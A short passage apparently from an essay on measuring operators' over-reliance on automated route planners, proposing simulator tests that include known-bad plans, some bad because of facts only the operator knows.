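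A transport company would also find over-reliance harder to measure, because the experimenters knew which exit was right and which products had defects, whereas nobody drives the alternative when a driver accepts a route. The company knows that the driver accepted the route but not whether that was a mistake. In a simulator, trainers can include plans they know are bad and count how many each operator accepts with and without an explanation.

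Such a test should include some plans that are bad because of facts the planner doesn't have. In the maze, everything people needed to find an error was on the screen, but a transport operator may be the only one who knows about a locked gate or a sick passenger. The planner doesn't have that information, so its explanation won't include it.
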